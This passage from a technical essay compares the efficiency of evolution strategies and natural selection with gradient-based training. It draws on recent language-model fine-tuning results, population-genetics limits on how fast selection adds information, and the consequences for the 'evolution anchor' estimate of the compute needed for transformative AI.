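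They compared the two versions in fourteen settings, on models of up to 14 billion weights, with five runs per setting. When LOO-ROLL used the saved evaluations for more directions per step, accuracy hardly changed, and thirteen of the fourteen differences were too small to distinguish from chance. When it used them for more steps in the same elapsed time, accuracy was significantly higher in eleven settings and significantly lower in none. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 80.0% for an 8-billion-weight model and from 71.2% to 79.1% for a 14-billion-weight model.

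Better gradient estimates did not help here, probably because standardizing the scores fixes the average size of the useful step. Sampling more directions reduces the random movement around that step without making it longer. A larger learning rate could have taken advantage of the lower error, but Kaya and Hashemi kept EGGROLL's learning rate for both methods. Their main comparison has no reinforcement learning baseline, so it shows that ES had room for improvement but not how its sample efficiency compares with GRPO's.

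### Memory and elapsed time

Sun, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *ESSAM*, object that Qiu and colleagues trained on only 200 examples, all in one batch. Sun and colleagues trained the same seven models on the standard split of GSM8K, with shuffled small batches. On this more conventional task, plain ES came last on every model, although it had clearly led on Countdown. Average accuracy rose from 70.1% before training to 76.0% with ES, 77.7% with PPO and 78.3% with GRPO.

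Sun and colleagues blame sharp optima, solutions that score well but get much worse after a small change to the weights. Their method, ESSAM, uses two rounds of copies per step. It uses the first round to estimate which direction increases the reward, then moves the weights a short distance the opposite way. It uses the second round to estimate the direction of improvement from there, then applies that update to the original weights. ESSAM averaged 78.3%, level with GRPO. This explanation fits poorly with the earlier finding by Lehman and colleagues that ES produces unusually robust networks. Sun and colleagues also show that ESSAM needs fewer steps than plain ES to reach a given reward, but each step scores twice as many copies, so part of that gain comes from the extra evaluations.

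The advantage in memory is much clearer. On average over the seven models, ESSAM needed 18 times less GPU memory than PPO and 10 times less than GRPO, because it doesn't store the data needed for a backward pass. PPO used 314 GiB for the model with 8 billion weights. Plain ES needs the same amount of memory as ESSAM.

The memory savings did not make training faster. Across the seven models, ESSAM took a total of 659 hours and GRPO took 367. A variant with a smaller first round took 340 hours and averaged 78.0%.

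| What one counts | Comparison | R against GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | Hoy and colleagues, ES with 100 steps | about 15 |
| FLOP | the same runs | 3.7 |
| GPU memory | Sun and colleagues, ESSAM | about 0.1 |
| Elapsed time | Sun and colleagues, ESSAM | 1.8 |

### Why thirty copies can be enough

The most likely explanation is that very few directions in weight space matter near a pretrained solution. Qiu and colleagues suggested this as a possibility, and Hoy and colleagues have since provided fairly direct evidence. If the score did not depend on the weights at all, ES would just wander at random, and after T steps with N copies the squared distance from the start would be

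α²Td/N

where α is the learning rate and d the number of weights. For their Qwen model and 100 steps, this gives a distance of 87. The measured distance after training on Countdown was 87.3. Over 500 steps, the squared distance grew within 4% of the predicted rate on both the Qwen and the Llama model. So almost all of the movement was random, yet the model learned the task. GRPO moved the weights a distance of only 1.0 to reach about the same accuracy, in a direction nearly at right angles to the ES update. Moving in a straight line from one solution to the other, Hoy and colleagues found no drop in accuracy along the way.

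With σ = 0.0015 and four billion weights, each noisy copy is also a distance of about 95 from the centre, almost a hundred times the length of GRPO's entire update. The copies still solve puzzles well enough for ES to learn from their scores, which would be impossible if moving the weights in most directions affected the model's answers.

The progress formula gives a rough estimate of the intrinsic dimension. In this formula, n directions achieve n/(n + k) of the progress of an exact gradient step, where k is the number of directions that matter. GRPO took about 80 steps, and ES with 30 copies needed 100 to 300 to match it. If GRPO's steps were ideal, k would be less than 100. They are not, so k is probably larger, but it cannot be anywhere near four billion. Work by Daria Korotyshova and colleagues (2025) also suggests a low intrinsic dimension. According to Sarkar and colleagues, Korotyshova's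 team used CMA-ES to tune only a set of scaling factors inside the weight matrices, and matched GRPO on mathematics problems in much less elapsed time.

The loss of general knowledge under ES suggests that random movement in the other directions eventually damages abilities that the reward does not measure, and the collapse at σ = 0.004 shows that the flat region is limited in size.

A second explanation is that both methods learn from a single number per response. As with the actions in a game, GRPO has to work out which of up to a thousand tokens earned the reward, while ES adds noise only once per copy of the model. This probably explains why R in computation is 3.7 here but was in the thousands on digit images, where gradient descent was trained on the right answers. But it cannot explain the result alone, because ES has to sort out billions of random numbers per copy, far more than the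 thousand token choices in a response, unless nearly all of those random numbers are irrelevant.

ES also discards information by averaging each copy's 200 answers into one score. Hoy and colleagues' 100 steps therefore used only 3,000 fitness evaluations, while GRPO used the reward of each of its 40,000 responses separately.

Qiu and colleagues and Hoy and colleagues needed only 30 copies of the model, so the ability to run large populations efficiently does not explain the accuracy. EGGROLL mainly reduces memory traffic, which saves time. Each copy still multiplies its inputs by the full weight matrix, so the number of FLOPs per response stays about the same.

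### What gradient descent had already done

Gradient descent produced the models that ES then improved, which limits what the results show about evolution as a search method. If every answer is either right or wrong, a score out of 200 carries less than 8 bits, so 3,000 scores carry less than 3 kilobytes. The weights of the Qwen3 model take up about 8 gigabytes. Whatever the model learned about Countdown from ES had to fit into those 3 kilobytes, so ES must have relied on arithmetic and language that the model already had.

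The same holds for GRPO, which started from the same weights and whose 40,000 rewards carry only about 5 kilobytes. The experiments are therefore a fair comparison of ES and reinforcement learning for fine-tuning. But they cover only the end of the search, so they provide little evidence about how much computation the earlier part requires. When EGGROLL trained a language model from scratch, R, measured in network runs, was in the tens of thousands. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that methods with one direction per update, such as MeZO, are unsuitable for pretraining.

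The smallest Qwen model solved 0.1% of the Countdown puzzles at the start. ES raised this to 14.4%, while PPO and GRPO stayed at or below 0.5%. So ES does not need a model that can already do the task, though even this model could read the puzzle and write an equation. Natural selection also modifies organisms that already work, and perhaps only a few directions matter for them too, but no other method built those organisms first, as gradient descent did for the language models. A more informative experiment would start ES and GRPO from checkpoints saved at different stages of pretraining and measure how quickly ES needs more copies as the starting model gets worse.

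## How fast natural selection can find improvements

We cannot compare natural selection with gradient descent on the same task, so most of what we know about the speed of selection comes from population genetics, the theory of how gene frequencies change. In one respect, selection in a sexual population resembles an evolution strategy more than a genetic algorithm, because it averages over the survivors.

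### The breeder's equation

Suppose the cows in a herd give 20 litres of milk a day on average, and a breeder lets only the best ones reproduce, which average 25 litres (with bulls of matching ancestry). The daughters will not average 25 litres, because part of their mothers' advantage came from good feed, luck and combinations of genes that break up in the next generation. Breeders call the share that does pass on the heritability, h². If S is the parents' advantage over the herd, the response R in the next generation is

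R = h²S

(In this equation only, R is the response, not the efficiency ratio.) With a heritability of 0.3, the daughters average 1.5 litres more than the old herd.

Russell Lande extended this to many traits at once in the 1970s:

Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

Here z̄ is the list of trait averages and W̄ is the population's average fitness. The selection gradient, ∇ ln W̄, gives the proportional rise in average fitness per unit of change in each trait average. The matrix G holds each trait's heritable variance on the diagonal and the heritable covariances between traits elsewhere. Grimmer (2026) points out in *Direct From Darwin* that this equation is literally gradient ascent, with G in place of the learning rate.

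Natural selection can follow a gradient without any organism calculating it. Animals on the fitter side of the average leave more offspring, so the average trait moves by the covariance between fitness and the trait. OpenAI-ES computes the same sum when it multiplies each copy's noise by its score and adds the results. If the traits are normally distributed, the same derivation shows that the population moves in the direction that increases its average fitness. The gradient is of the logarithm of average fitness because only fitness relative to the rest of the population matters.

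Natural selection differs from an evolution strategy mainly in that a population can only use the variation it has, while an engineer chooses the strategy's noise. Suppose arm length and leg length each have a heritable variance of 4, with a covariance of 3 because many genes lengthen both. If selection favours longer arms and longer legs, with a gradient of 0.1 for each, both grow by 4 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.7 per generation. If it favours longer arms and shorter legs just as strongly, arms grow and legs shrink by only 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. With a covariance of 4, neither length would respond to this selection until new mutations affected one limb without the other.

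Selection also uses up the variation it works on. Breeders can measure G and predict the response to selection fairly well for the next few generations, but over thousands of generations the response depends on how fast mutation supplies new variation.

### Selection on one mutation at a time

Lande's equation describes a population that already varies. A simple model shows that selection also follows the gradient when the only variation comes from new mutations.

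Suppose a genome is a list of continuous numbers, x, whose fitness is a fixed, smooth function f(x). The parent leaves one exact copy and one mutant, x + δ, where δ is tiny and equally likely to point in any direction. The mutant replaces the parent with a probability that rises with its fitness advantage. The parts of successful mutations perpendicular to the gradient cancel on average, so the average successful step points along the gradient. Whitelam and colleagues proved a similar result for small mutations in neural networks.

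The argument also applies to a whole population if each mutation either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one arises. It still holds when many mutations are present at once, as long as recombination mixes them thoroughly and each is too small to change the value of the others. The steps of the mutations that spread then add up.

The model omits important features of real populations. An organism's fitness depends on its rivals, prey and parasites, which are also evolving, so the fitness landscape changes as the population adapts. This makes evolution more like training a game player against copies of itself than like minimizing a fixed loss. The model also omits species that split, animals that learn, choose mates or copy each other, and genes that spread at the expense of the rest of the genome.

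Calling the model stochastic gradient descent would also be misleading. The noise in stochastic gradient descent has structure because it comes from the choice of training examples. For example, if two weights respond to the same feature of the data, a batch in which that feature is unusually common pushes both at once. The model's noise has no preferred direction. Letting the environment vary from generation to generation could add structure, which would partly answer this objection.

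A harder objection is that the result was almost inevitable. If mutations are tiny and favour no direction, only the gradient gives the search a preferred direction, and nearly any search that prefers better variants will follow it on average. The result therefore doesn't show whether a search is efficient. The simple genetic algorithm and OpenAI-ES both follow the gradient on average, but by the earlier calculation the genetic algorithm needs about 170 evaluations per weight to match an exact gradient step, while OpenAI-ES needs two.

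Grimmer derives a closer correspondence for asexual populations. He divides the population into groups of relatives and follows the centre of each group. Each generation, mutation adds some variance, μ², to every trait. Whatever part of this doesn't widen the group has to show up as random movement of the group's centre, so the variance of that movement is, to a first approximation,

W = μ² − (change in the group's own variance)

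With this noise added, ordinary gradient descent and several more advanced optimizers accurately simulate an evolving population, and Adam does too after a small change to its momentum. Grimmer starts from a population so large that chance doesn't affect selection. The equations therefore contain the exact fitness gradient and leave out how many organisms had to live and die to produce it.

### How long one improvement takes

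Most beneficial mutations disappear. A new mutation starts in one organism. In a stable population, an organism leaves one surviving offspring on average, or 1 + s if the mutation gives it an advantage s. If s = 0.03 and offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the first carrier has a 36% chance of leaving no surviving offspring.

Let p be the probability that the mutation's descendants never die out. Each surviving offspring starts a lineage with the same probability p, which gives

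1 − p = e^(−(1+s)p)

J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that a mutation with a small advantage s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the population, or reaching fixation. A mutation with a 3% advantage, which is large for a mutation, therefore has about a 6% chance of fixation.

In a finite population, even a useless mutation has some chance of fixation. One of the N copies of a gene alive today will eventually be the ancestor of all of them, so the chance is 1/N for each copy. Motoo Kimura combined luck and selection in one formula, which for organisms with a single copy of each gene is

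fixation probability = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Strictly, the N in the exponent should be the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would show the same random drift as the real one. It is often far smaller than the actual population size, because populations crash and some individuals leave many more offspring than others. The table uses a common estimate for humans, about 10,000.

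| Advantage s | N × s | Chance of fixation, compared with a useless mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 300 | 580 times as high |
| 0.1% | 10 | 20 times |
| 0.01% | 1 | 2.3 times |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| −0.01% (harmful) | −1 | 0.3 times |

Selection has little effect on the fate of a mutation whose advantage s is well below 1/N, where N is the population size. This is a sampling problem like the one evolution strategies have with noisy scores. Luck makes the number of surviving offspring vary by about one from organism to organism, so it takes about 1/s² lives to distinguish an advantage of s from chance. For s = 0.01%, that is 100 million lives, or 10,000 organisms for 10,000 generations. Over that many generations, drift alone would usually have fixed or lost the gene.

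#### Sweeps

Mutations that escape early loss still take a long time to spread. Each generation, selection multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1 + s. To get from one carrier in N to all but one, that ratio has to grow from about 1/N to about N, a factor of N². The number of generations is therefore about

2 ln(N)/s

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, calculates how long a mutation with a 3% fitness advantage (s = 0.03) takes to spread through a population of 100,000. The time is 2 ln(100,000)/0.03, or 768 generations, which would be about 19,000 years for humans and 11 days for a bacterium that divides every 20 minutes. With 500,000 organisms it takes 875 generations, so five times the population adds only 14% to the time.

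About 77 million organisms live during the 768 generations it takes to establish one 3% improvement. Many sweeps can run at the same time if the population recombines, so a species can accumulate far more improvements than its total number of lives divided by 77 million.

Waiting for the mutation can take even longer than the sweep. Yudkowsky considers a population of a million with a copying error rate of 10⁻⁸ per base per generation. A particular error then occurs about once every 100 generations and has a 6% chance of spreading each time, so the average wait is about 1,700 generations, followed by a sweep of about 920. A larger population does help here, because ten times as many organisms produce the mutation ten times as often.

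Natural selection takes longer to find an improvement that depends on another. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to carriers of gene A. While 1% of the population carries A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, so its chance of fixation is about 0.1%, compared with 10% once everyone has A. Adaptations with many parts that depend on each other therefore tend to evolve in sequence, with each part spreading after the one before it has become common. A gradient step changes every weight at once, including weights that are only useful together, although it too can only make a small change to each.

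Populations can also adapt without sweeps. Milk yield, for example, depends on many genes, most of which already exist in several versions in the herd. Breeders who select for higher yield see a response in the next generation, because selection makes thousands of these versions slightly more or less common without carrying any of them to fixation. Sweep times are therefore a poor guide to how fast such traits can change.

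### Bits per generation

Another kind of limit applies to all the genes together. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive, selection has picked one child in eight, which takes three yes-or-no choices, or 3 bits of information. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, the sequel to Yudkowsky's essay, uses this example to argue for a limit of 3 bits per generation and traces the argument back to Kimura. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* also counts Kimura among the first to treat selection as a way of gaining information.

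Kimura's 1961 paper measured the information gained through selection by how unlikely the outcome would be without it. A gene version with a frequency of one in 1,024 has a one in 1,024 chance of spreading to the whole population by random drift, so selection that reliably spreads it that far gains 10 bits. In Kimura's calculation, the number of bits gained per generation is the genetic load divided by ln 2. The load is roughly the share of reproduction that a population gives up because not everyone is as fit as the fittest. Assuming a plausible load, he estimated that higher animals had gained on the order of 10⁸ bits since the Cambrian, about 500 million years ago.

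Richard Worden reached a similarly low limit in 1995, but he measured information in the phenotype, the organism's traits. His measure is high when nearly all members of a population share the same few trait values. He concluded that the information in any part of the phenotype cannot grow faster than the selection on that part allows, which is typically a small fraction of a bit per generation. This limit applies with or without sexual reproduction.

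#### Recombination

David MacKay's textbook on information theory (2003) seemed to contradict this. In his model, a genome has G sites that are each right or wrong, and fitness is the number of right ones. Parents produce twice as many children as the population can hold, and the fitter half survives. With mutation alone, the population gains at most about one right site per generation, but with recombination it gains on the order of √G.

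If half the sites are right on average, the number of right sites varies between organisms with a standard deviation of √G/2. Selecting the better half raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√G. With 10,000 sites, that is 40 more right sites in one generation. The survivors are then more alike, and in an asexual population only mutation can make them differ again. Recombination reshuffles the survivors' genes and restores most of the variation, so the gain settles at about 0.31√G per generation while about half the sites are right. By this calculation, a recombining population gets all 10,000 sites right after about 250 generations, if it is large enough not to lose good versions by chance, compared with about 5,000 generations for an asexual one.

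MacKay and Worden counted different things. A correct site counts as a full bit only if selection has fixed it. In the first generation, the 40 extra correct sites raise the probability that any given site is correct from 50% to 50.4%. This departure from chance amounts to about 0.46 bits of information over all 10,000 sites, which is compatible with a limit of one bit for selecting the better half. But the information grows with the square of the shift in probability, so the total is about 30 bits after ten generations. Over all 250 generations, the population gains 10,000 bits, an average of 40 per generation. The low limit therefore fails in MacKay's model even by this stricter measure.

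The model's weakness is its assumption that each site adds the same amount to fitness regardless of the others. If good combinations matter, recombination can break them up, and the √G gain need not hold. The model also assumes the best case for variation, with both versions common at every site from the start. Still, the earlier limit was supposed to hold for any form of selection, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. Yudkowsky's essay now has an addendum reporting that a simulation of a sexual population, with four children per couple and the better half surviving, did not match its result. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* accepts the square-root rate for random mating and suggests that Worden's assumptions may exclude this case.

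MacKay's model allows a direct comparison with a gradient method because all the methods in the table solve the same problem and are measured by the number of genomes they score. The populations have 1,000 parents and 2,000 children per generation.

| Method | Fitness evaluations to get 10,000 sites right |
|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 1, plus a backward sweep |
| Change one site at a time and keep improvements | 10,000 |
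| Population with recombination | about 500,000 |
| Population without recombination | about 10 million |

This problem is the best case for the gradient because fitness is a simple sum. If each site is treated as a continuous number, one gradient reveals the right setting of every site. Changing one site at a time does well only because someone can hold the other 9,999 sites fixed and compare two exact scores, which no living population can do. The recombining population tests each site against thousands of different backgrounds, and its gene frequencies work like the centre of an evolution strategy, averaging over many survivors. Its advantage over the asexual population resembles the gain from averaging a genetic algorithm's parents, although a living population takes several generations to do the averaging.

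#### A limit that grows with the population

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a general limit on how fast selection can add information to the genome. They imagine the same population evolving many times, with and without selection. They define the information as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of outcomes, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If selection always sets n positions of the DNA to a particular one of the four bases and leaves the rest to chance, the genome contains 2n bits.

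The information can describe the state of the whole population, the genome of a random member, or that member's traits. The population's information is at least as large as the genome's, which is at least as large as the traits'. A limit on the population's information therefore also limits the other two.

The price is the variation in fitness, which they measure by

C = Σ x w log₂ w

The sum runs over all genotypes, x is a genotype's frequency and w is its fitness relative to the average. If half a population has a relative fitness of 1.01 and the other half 0.99, C is about 0.00007 bits. For weak selection like this, C is approximately the variance in fitness divided by 2 ln 2. Fisher's fundamental theorem equates the rise in fitness due to selection with the genetic variance in fitness. *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) interprets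 this variance as a measure of the information that the population gains about its environment.

Hledík and colleagues' limit on the gain per generation is

gain ≤ kNC

where N is the population size. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents. The limit is about N times higher than Kimura's and Worden's. Each of the N births is a separate chance for selection to influence what happens next, and C is the influence per parent chosen.

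Kimura and Worden left out chance, and their limits hold when selection is overwhelming. Suppose that one organism in 100 has a useful gene and only it can reproduce. The gene reaches everyone in one generation, a gain of log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. C is also 6.6 bits, so the population gains one bit per unit of C. If the advantage is weak, the population gains up to N bits per unit. Strong selection gives less information per unit because much of C goes toward spreading the gene quickly, and only the final outcome counts as information.

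For humans, Hledík and colleagues take an effective population size of 10,000 and C = 0.03. The limit is then 600 bits per generation, or 6 × 10⁸ bits in a million generations, which is enough to specify 10% of the genome. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection must have been strong and changing environments must have reversed some of the gains. The limit is therefore a poor estimate of the actual rate. *A general approximation for the dynamics of quantitative traits* (2015) discusses another limit, based on how fast a population's fitness is increasing. That limit falls to zero when adaptation stops, whereas C stays positive because selection still has to remove harmful mutations.

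#### Holding on to information

Mutation constantly erases information that selection has gained, and here too weak selection on many genes maintains the most information per unit of C. Strong selection, which removes each harmful mutation as soon as it appears, can maintain about 0.69/μ bits per unit of C, where μ is the mutation rate per site. Weak selection can maintain up to N/(μ(1 + 4Nμ)) bits per unit of C.

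Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 freely recombining sites. The right version of each site gave a 1% advantage. N × s was 0.4, so chance strongly influenced each site. Each site held 0.088 bits on average, and all 1,000 together held 88 bits, at a C of 0.0012 per generation. Keeping the same information under strong selection would have taken roughly fifty times as much variation in fitness.

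Selection has little effect on any single gene whose advantage is below 1/N, but if a trait depends on thousands of such genes, the small biases add up and the trait moves reliably. Evolution strategies rely on the same effect when they learn from an update that has only a 4% correlation with the gradient.

In the simulations, the population kept less information at every level of C without recombination, because without it a good gene version is inherited together with any bad ones in the same genome. Hledík and colleagues cite a result by Chris Watkins (2008) that asexual organisms can't keep more than about ln(N)/μ bits, even if the variation in fitness is unlimited.

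### What selection can learn at all

In his theory of evolvability (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked what kinds of behaviour selection can find in a reasonable time. In his model, a genome encodes a rule r that gives a response of +1 or −1 to every situation x, and an ideal rule f gives the best response. A genome's performance is the average of r(x)f(x) over the situations that organisms meet, so it is 1 for a perfect rule and 0 for guessing.

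In Valiant's model of evolution, a genome produces a limited number of mutants each generation, and each mutant is tested in only a limited number of situations. If some mutants are better by a detectable margin, one of them becomes the next parent. Otherwise a mutant with about the same performance does. Valiant calls a class of rules evolvable if this process gets close to any ideal rule in the class, and if the generations, mutants and situations needed grow only polynomially with the problem size n (like n³ rather than 2ⁿ). He showed that one simple class, rules that give the positive response only if certain features are all present, is evolvable when all situations are equally likely.

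In 2008, working from an earlier version of the theory, Vitaly Feldman proved that evolvability is equivalent to a restricted form of learning. The learner can only make correlational statistical queries, in which it proposes a function φ(x) and receives the average of φ(x)f(x), with some error. It never sees an individual example x with its right answer f(x). Such a learner can easily simulate evolution, since the performance of each mutant is exactly such an average. To show that evolution can simulate the learner, Feldman designed mutations that change the rule slightly in the direction of φ. Whether such a mutant survives depends on the answer to the query, so the genome ends up storing that answer.

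Evolution is therefore more powerful than it seemed. If the distribution of situations is fixed, selection can find anything that is learnable from averages over examples, including averages that don't have the form φ(x)f(x). But Feldman showed that if one mechanism has to work for every possible distribution, it can't find some fairly simple rules, such as linear threshold functions, which add up weighted features and respond when the total is high enough.

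Natural selection can't feasibly find some rules, even when the distribution of situations is fixed. A parity rule, for example, depends on whether an odd or even number of features in a chosen set are present. With 50 yes-or-no features there are about 10¹⁵ such rules, and when all situations are equally likely, the rules are uncorrelated with each other. Any candidate then has a correlation of at least 0.001 with at most a million of them. If selection can't detect smaller correlations, it needs on the order of a billion candidates before one is noticeably better than guessing, and each additional feature doubles that number. A learner that sees individual examples can find the rule from about 60 of them by solving a system of equations.

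Gradient descent on the average loss has much the same limitation. For a squared error, the gradient for one weight is the average of r(x)r′(x) minus the average of f(x)r′(x), where f(x) is the right answer, r(x) is the network's output, and r′(x) is the derivative of that output with respect to the weight. Only the second average depends on the right answers, and it is a correlational query. If the distribution is known and the averages contain some error, gradient descent gets only the kind of information that selection could also get, so it can't learn parity in general either. Backpropagation does get more of this information, because one backward pass answers a separate query for every weight. Training on small batches with very precise arithmetic can in principle get around the limit on parity, because it uses individual examples.

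We can't tell from Valiant's theory how large that advantage is in nature. "Polynomial" covers both n and n¹⁰. Mutation in his model can also be any efficient randomised program, including programs far more elaborate than the copying errors and recombination in real genomes.

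## From measured gaps to the evolution anchor, premise by premise

The evolution anchor puts the computation needed to train a transformative AI at about 10⁴¹ FLOP, on the assumption that machine learning is about as efficient as natural selection. The experiments with evolutionary algorithms suggest an argument for a lower figure:

1. To reach the same performance, gradient methods need R times less computation than evolutionary algorithms.
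2. Natural selection is no more efficient than those algorithms.
3. The same gap holds for the search that produced general intelligence.
4. The anchor should therefore be about 10⁴¹/R FLOP.

The conclusion follows only if R always means the ratio of FLOP between a search like natural selection and a gradient method, on a problem like building general intelligence. No experiment has measured that ratio. Ahuja and Schmidt collected the criticisms of the anchor and listed how far each would move it. They found that the inefficiency of evolutionary algorithms would lower the anchor, but could not estimate by how much.

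### Who would lower the anchor, and how

Cotra gave the anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast, and her report gives reasons why an engineer could do better than a rerun of natural selection. Population sizes depend on how many animals a habitat can feed, so they were probably much larger than an efficient search would need. The signal from survival and reproduction was also often very noisy. However, she expected some machine learning researchers to argue that training would take more computation than all of evolution, and although she disagreed, she thought the anchor should allow for their view.

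In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn cut the evolution anchor's weight to 3%, or 5% in a version that reflects his overall impression. He argues that gradient descent is much more efficient than evolutionary algorithms, and that machine learning systems can skip large parts of evolution by taking in a great deal of human knowledge. His summary doesn't quantify either reason.

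Lowering the weight reduces the probability assigned to 10⁴¹ being the right requirement, whereas dividing by R replaces 10⁴¹ with a smaller requirement. Going from 10% to 3% moves seven percentage points of probability to other estimates, whatever R is. Hobbhahn's median date for affordable training was about 2036, against about 2052 for Cotra. But he also assumed faster algorithmic progress and lowered the FLOP per second that he expected a transformative AI to need relative to a human brain, so the evolution anchor may account for little of the difference.

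Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, consider a third possibility, in which engineers keep using evolutionary algorithms but run them better than nature did. They estimate that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any time. Simulating a billion years of neural activity within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, depending on how detailed the neuron simulation must be. (The inputs they list seem to give 10³⁴ at the low end.) The total would be roughly 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, a range that includes Cotra's figure. They then argue that an engineer could avoid much of nature's waste, which might save "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude".

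This saving comes from replacing natural selection with a well-run evolutionary algorithm, while R measures the further gain from replacing an evolutionary algorithm with a gradient method. If both hold, they multiply, so a saving of 10⁵ and an R of 3,000 would lower the anchor to about 3 × 10³². If natural selection turned out to be better than the algorithms, the first replacement would raise the anchor and cancel part of the reduction from R.

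The saving is also limited. Taking 25 orders of magnitude off 10⁴¹ leaves 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is about ten seconds of one human brain's activity at Cotra's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A person's brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 32, so the saving on 10⁴¹ can't exceed 17 orders of magnitude unless a machine can learn from experience with less computation than a brain.

### Which R to use

The table divides 10⁴¹ by values of R, measured in computation, from the experiments and the theory. The last three rows use the evolution strategy's worst case, in which it needs two runs per weight to match one exact gradient step. That gradient step takes about as much computation as three runs. The final two rows apply this worst case to the three billion base pairs of the human genome and the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses.

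| Comparison | R in computation | 10⁴¹/R, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm against DQN, Atari | 0.2 | 5 × 10⁴¹ |
| OpenAI-ES against A3C, Atari | about 1 | 10⁴¹ |
| ES against GRPO, fine-tuning a language model | about 10 | 10⁴⁰ |
| ES against gradient descent, digit images | about 3,000 | 3 × 10³⁷ |
| ES against gradient descent, photographs | up to 67,000 | 1.5 × 10³⁶ |
| Worst case, network with 3.3 million weights | 2 million | 5 × 10³⁴ |
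| Worst case, one weight per base pair | 2 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Worst case, one weight per synapse | 7 × 10¹³ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |

The results span more than 14 orders of magnitude, and there are good reasons not to take any row at face value.

Much of the spread in the ratios comes from the gradient method, which had an exact gradient only on the labelled images. Animals get no labels, but a stream of sights and sounds provides the right answers for a learner that predicts what comes next. Language models train on this kind of prediction, and developers can use it wherever there is enough data, so the higher ratios in the image rows may be more accurate for most of an AI's training. A small language model trained from scratch had a ratio of about 22,000 in network runs, in the same range as the image rows.

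R also changes with the target, as it did on the simulated two-legged walker. Nobody has run an evolutionary method and a gradient method side by side up to anything like human ability. Estimating R for that target from digit images therefore means extrapolating far beyond the range of the data.

The worst-case rows also depend on what counts as a weight. Moving from base pairs to synapses changes the anchor by a factor of more than 30,000. The synapse row assumes that selection set each connection separately, but the genome is far too small for that. In the most extreme version, which uses the roughly 170 evaluations per weight that a simple genetic algorithm needs, the synapse row becomes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, took roughly that much. GPT-4 did not have an effect like the Industrial Revolution's, so a discount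 that large turns the anchor into an upper bound that has already failed.

The 10⁴¹ is uncertain too. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives the anchor as 10⁴⁵, which differs from Cotra's calculation but matches a separate estimate by Ege Erdil that Ahuja and Schmidt describe. Erdil treats the Earth as a computer that runs on sunlight. At the minimum energy physics allows for erasing one bit of information, the Earth's yearly energy would be enough for about 10⁴⁷ erasures. He then removes about 11 orders of magnitude, because a FLOP takes many erasures, real systems work far from the physical limit, the Earth is much warmer than the 3 kelvin assumed at first, and most sunlight doesn't contribute to evolution. This leaves 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

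Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of the human body, measured as FLOP in the brain per calorie eaten. Their upper bound was about 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP and their best guess about 2 × 10³⁷ FLOP. This change in method moves the anchor about as far as an R of several thousand would, without any claim about gradient descent. They consider the conversion from energy to FLOP strange and possibly flawed.

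### Whether natural selection is as good as its imitations

The measured values of R come from engineered algorithms, which may be poor models of natural evolution. Grimmer complains that modern evolutionary algorithms often give up fidelity to evolution in favour of heuristics from physics or loose biological metaphors. *GO-EA in the light of SGD* (2023) starts from a model closer to biology, the Gillespie–Orr mutational landscape, which is standard in population genetics. It reports that a simple class of evolutionary algorithms based on this landscape approximates stochastic gradient descent well, both in theory and on handwritten digits. This strengthens the link between biology and gradients, but two algorithms can follow similar paths while using different numbers of trials per step, so the result cannot replace a measurement of R.

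Natural selection looks worse than the algorithms in several ways. The main one Shulman and Bostrom give is that it was not directed at intelligence. A larger brain needs more energy and more time to mature, and where most animals die young, an ability to learn has little time to become useful. Much of selection's power went to other things, such as the arms race between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal before.

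One can roughly bound how much faster intelligence could have evolved if it had been the only target of selection. The limit on how fast selection can add information to a genome is proportional to the variation in fitness. Suppose, as a guess, that differences in intelligence caused 1% of that variation. An engineer who selected only for intelligence could then add information about it up to 100 times as fast, a saving of two orders of magnitude. Saving ten orders of magnitude this way would require a share of one in ten billion, where chance would swamp selection in any population of ordinary size. The larger savings in Shulman and Bostrom's range must therefore come mostly from elsewhere, such as tests of each candidate that take less computation.

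Noise is another disadvantage. *Drift-diffusion threshold*, an essay on natural selection and AI, starts from the premise that noise limits how small a fitness difference selection can act on. An engineer can remove most of the noise by replaying the same game or scoring every candidate on the same images. The digit experiments did this, and their R is still large. If natural selection resembles an evolution strategy with much noisier scores, it is less efficient than those experiments suggest.

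Selection receives only one score per life, but OpenAI-ES also receives only one score per episode, so the measured R already includes the resulting loss of sample efficiency. Discounting the anchor separately for this would count it twice.

Other features, most clearly recombination, make natural selection look better. In MacKay's model, a recombining population needed about 50 evaluations per site, more than an evolution strategy needs per weight but fewer than a simple genetic algorithm needs. The ranking is loose because the problems differ, but it gives no reason to think natural selection is thousands of times worse than these algorithms at the mechanics of search.

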